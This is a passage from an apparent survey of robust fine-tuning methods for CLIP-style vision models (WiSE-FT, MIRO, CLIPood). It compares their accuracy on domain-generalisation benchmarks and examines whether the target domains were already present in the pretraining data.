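Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, apply the correction after training. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the network in the ordinary way and then mixes the old and new weights:

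θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. In the one-weight example, α = ½ also gives 4. With many weights, L2-SP mainly restrains those that have little effect on the source loss, while WiSE-FT moves every weight back by the same fraction.

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, so the model must have a working last layer. CLIP has one because it can compare an image with a written description of each class. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of the dataset, whose images include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual settings.

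| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal mix of the two (α = ½) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The mix was more accurate than either of the models it combined, both on ImageNet and on the shifted images. Choosing α by accuracy on the shifted images would have raised average accuracy on them to only 77.4%, so a developer who always uses α = ½ loses little accuracy. In a similar test with a smaller CLIP model, an L2-SP-style penalty did worse than the best mixes at every strength tested.

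Mixing the weights of the original and retrained models may help partly because the two are confident about different images. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in models with only the last layer retrained, where mixing weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The original model was usually more confident on shifted images and the retrained one on ImageNet, so the more accurate model tended to determine the combined prediction in each case.

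Mixing also makes the choice of learning rate less important. A tenfold change in the learning rate altered accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images, so a developer with only source images could hardly have noticed that the choice mattered.

### Staying close in features and outputs

Small changes to a network's weights can greatly change its predictions, so other methods constrain what the network computes rather than only its weights.

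MIRO, the method of Cha and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and compares features at several layers. In the version they used, it minimises

source loss + λ × average over images of Σ [ log *s*_k + (*z*_k − *z*⁰_k)²/*s*_k ]

where *z*_k is feature *k* in the network being trained, *z*⁰_k is the same feature in the frozen copy, and *s*_k is a positive number learned for each feature. A large *s*_k lets the feature change more freely but adds log *s*_k to the penalty.

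If a feature's average squared change is *d*, the best value of *s*_k is *d* and the feature adds log *d* + 1 to the sum. Increasing *d* from 0.01 to 0.1 then raises the sum by as much as increasing it from 0.1 to 1. With a plain squared penalty, the second increase would add ten times as much as the first. MIRO therefore favours keeping most features almost unchanged but allows some to change a lot if the task requires it. The learned values of *s*_k were larger in later layers, so early features changed least.

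Cha and colleagues derived the penalty by imagining an "oracle" network that works in every domain. They wanted the trained network's features to share as much information as possible with the oracle's, and used the pretrained network as a stand-in for it. The method should therefore work best when pretraining covered the target well. Their results on the five standard datasets fit this:

| Pretrained network | Plain fine-tuning | MIRO |
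|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.3 million ImageNet images | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| RegNet, 3.6 billion Instagram images | 68.0% | 74.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer, 400 million captioned images | 61.1% | 73.7% |

When the network was pretrained on ImageNet, a stronger penalty tended to lower accuracy on cartoons and sketches, which are rare in ImageNet. On Camelyon17's tissue slides, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, MIRO raised average accuracy across the five hospitals only from 94.9% to 95.6%.

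*CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains only CLIP's image encoder. It keeps the class descriptions and the frozen text encoder that processes them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning replaces the descriptions with a new last layer. The image encoder learns to match each image to its own class description better than to the others, by a margin that grows as the descriptions become less alike. For a picture of a bobcat, the margin over "car" is therefore larger than the margin over "coyote", which helps preserve the relations between classes that CLIP learned from text.

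CLIPood also averages the network's weights over the whole run, including the pretrained weights, and gives the beginning and end of training the most influence. With its usual setting, the first tenth and the last tenth of the steps each supply about 20% of the average. Shu and colleagues got 63.5% accuracy on DomainNet with this average, 62.7% when they replaced it with WiSE-FT, and 62.3% when they replaced it with SWAD, which averages weights from a stretch of the run chosen by validation loss.

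### One comparison on one pretrained model

These papers used different versions of CLIP and different settings. In their work on large-scale pretraining, Teterwak and colleagues compared the methods on the same vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. It was pretrained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. The table gives accuracy on the target domain. The last row is for a model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, and tested on the rest.

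| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | PACS | TerraIncognita | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.5% | 85.4% | 97.0% | 33.2% | 82.4% | 71.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.5% | 75.0% | 85.2% | 39.0% | 77.9% | 65.5% |
| LP-FT | 51.3% | 75.5% | 88.4% | 38.5% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| SWAD | 57.9% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 49.0% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| MIRO | 57.5% | 85.8% | 96.4% | 54.3% | 81.1% | 75.0% |
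| CLIPood | 63.6% | 88.3% | 96.8% | 58.5% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the target too | 70.4% | 86.2% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on every dataset except TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset, where it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%. On PACS, accuracy fell by nearly 12 points. LP-FT recovered little of the lost accuracy, although it had worked well for Kumar and colleagues. MIRO and CLIPood recovered most or all of it.

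The average gains depend heavily on TerraIncognita, a dataset of camera-trap images. On the other four datasets, CLIP averages 81.1% without fine-tuning, 80.2% with MIRO and 83.0% with CLIPood. TerraIncognita therefore accounts for all of MIRO's advantage over CLIP without fine-tuning, and about three-quarters of CLIPood's. On PACS, a developer would have done slightly better not to fine-tune this model at all.

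The comparison with plain fine-tuning also depends on how gently the network is trained. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, so plain fine-tuning had a learning rate of 0.00005, while CLIPood's recommended rates are five to ten times lower. Shu and colleagues gave plain fine-tuning their own low learning rates and started its last layer from CLIP's class descriptions. With OpenAI's version of CLIP, they got these averages over the same five datasets:

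| Method | TerraIncognita | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.4% | 70.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning, gentle settings | 60.9% | 76.7% |
| CLIPood | 60.4% | 78.6% |

CLIPood's lead over plain fine-tuning is 1.9 points here and 12.6 points in the other comparison. On TerraIncognita it has no lead. Most of the damage from fine-tuning therefore seems avoidable without a special penalty. But a low learning rate and a well-initialised last layer also keep the network near its starting point, so this result supports staying close to that point while weakening the case for any particular method of doing so.

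Shu and colleagues also ran the rival methods in their own code on DomainNet. Plain fine-tuning scored 59.9%, WiSE-FT 60.8%, LP-FT 61.0%, MIRO 61.3% and CLIPood 63.5%. All four regularisers improved on plain fine-tuning, but only CLIPood, which Shu and colleagues developed themselves, gained more than 1.5 points.

### Images that pretraining had already matched to their labels

A regulariser that preserves what CLIP knows should help most where CLIP was already right. To test this, Teterwak and colleagues measured how well the pretrained model matched each target image *x* to the description of its correct class *y*:

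alignment = *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) / (‖*f*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*y*)‖)

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers CLIP produces for the image, and *g*(*y*) is the list it produces for a text such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.4, which often contained the class name in writing. They called the remaining images well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and poorly aligned if they scored below it. In many of the poorly aligned images, the object is small or its surroundings dominate, as with a car in front of a historic building.

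Training used all the source images, and only the test images were split. The table shows the averages with and without TerraIncognita.

| Method | Well aligned, all five | Well aligned, without TerraIncognita | Poorly aligned, all five | Poorly aligned, without TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 89.6% | 48.1% | 59.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1% | 78.4% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
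| CLIPood | 84.7% | 90.0% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| MIRO with a simple weight average | 84.1% | 89.5% | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| Trained on the target too | 91.0% | 90.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

On poorly aligned images, the best method reached 57.2%, compared with 75.8% for the model also trained on the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely mostly on pretrained features and learn little that is new and general from the source domains.

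The well-aligned images support this conclusion. Outside TerraIncognita, CLIP without fine-tuning scored within a point of the target-trained model, so it had almost no room to improve, and a regulariser could at best keep accuracy from falling. On the well-aligned PACS images, CLIPood corrected 70 of the original model's 211 mistakes but introduced 179 new ones.

Results on the poorly aligned images are not as poor as the overall average suggests. Outside TerraIncognita, CLIPood improved on the original model by 7.4 points, closing about half the gap to the target-trained model. The split selects images that suit the original model badly, so any new model might be expected to improve on it somewhat. But plain fine-tuning scored 4.4 points lower than the original on the same images, so CLIPood seems to have learned something from the source domains that carried over to them.

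Low alignment may also partly reflect images that are difficult for any model. Teterwak and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without text, using MIRO with a simple weight average. DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the well-aligned Office-Home images and 58.9% on the poorly aligned ones, close to OpenCLIP's 90.7% and 60.0%. The split was based on how well OpenCLIP matched images to text, so DINOv2 would be expected to do worse on the poorly aligned images only if they were harder to classify or also rarer in its pretraining data.

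### Were the target domains unseen?

The sketches in PACS and the clipart in Office-Home are hardly unseen domains for CLIP, because it was trained on images from the web, where both are common. Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some target images in LAION-400M.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics) in the training data matter. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort a version of LAION-400M with near-duplicates removed. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on photographs and renditions, after removing misclassified images from the test sets.

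| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Adding renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. All three training sets were the same size, so the number of images can't explain the difference. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings came from having seen drawings. Some of this ability was real, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

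Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so their experiment doesn't show how well MIRO or CLIPood would work on a CLIP model that had never seen a drawing. MIRO gained 1.7 points with the ImageNet network and 12.6 with CLIP, which suggests that the gain on such a model would be much smaller than with the original CLIP, although the two networks also differ in design.

A model doesn't necessarily learn from pretraining images that resemble the target images. Teterwak and colleagues divided target images by their similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for images with a close match and 95.6% for the rest. On VLCS, accuracy was slightly lower for images with a close match. How well pretraining had connected an image to its label predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity did.

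A developer may not care whether an accurate model generalised from the source domains or retained something from pretraining. The distinction matters when the target is unlike anything common on the web, because there may be little worth preserving. TerraIncognita is the closest of the five datasets to this case. CLIP alone classified only a third of its pictures correctly, so preserving its predictions could not have produced CLIPood's 58.5%. The network must have learned much of the task from the source cameras, and staying close to the pretrained features helped that learning carry over to a new camera. WiSE-FT shows the same pattern on iWildCam, where mixing in the original weights raised the score on new cameras by 6.2 points even though CLIP scored below 30% there without fine-tuning.

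CLIPood was still 34 points below the target-trained model on TerraIncognita. The true gap may be smaller, since camera traps take pictures in bursts and a random split can put nearly identical pictures in both the training and test sets. But on the poorly aligned camera-trap pictures, the best method reached only 24.9%, compared with 83.2% for the target-trained model.
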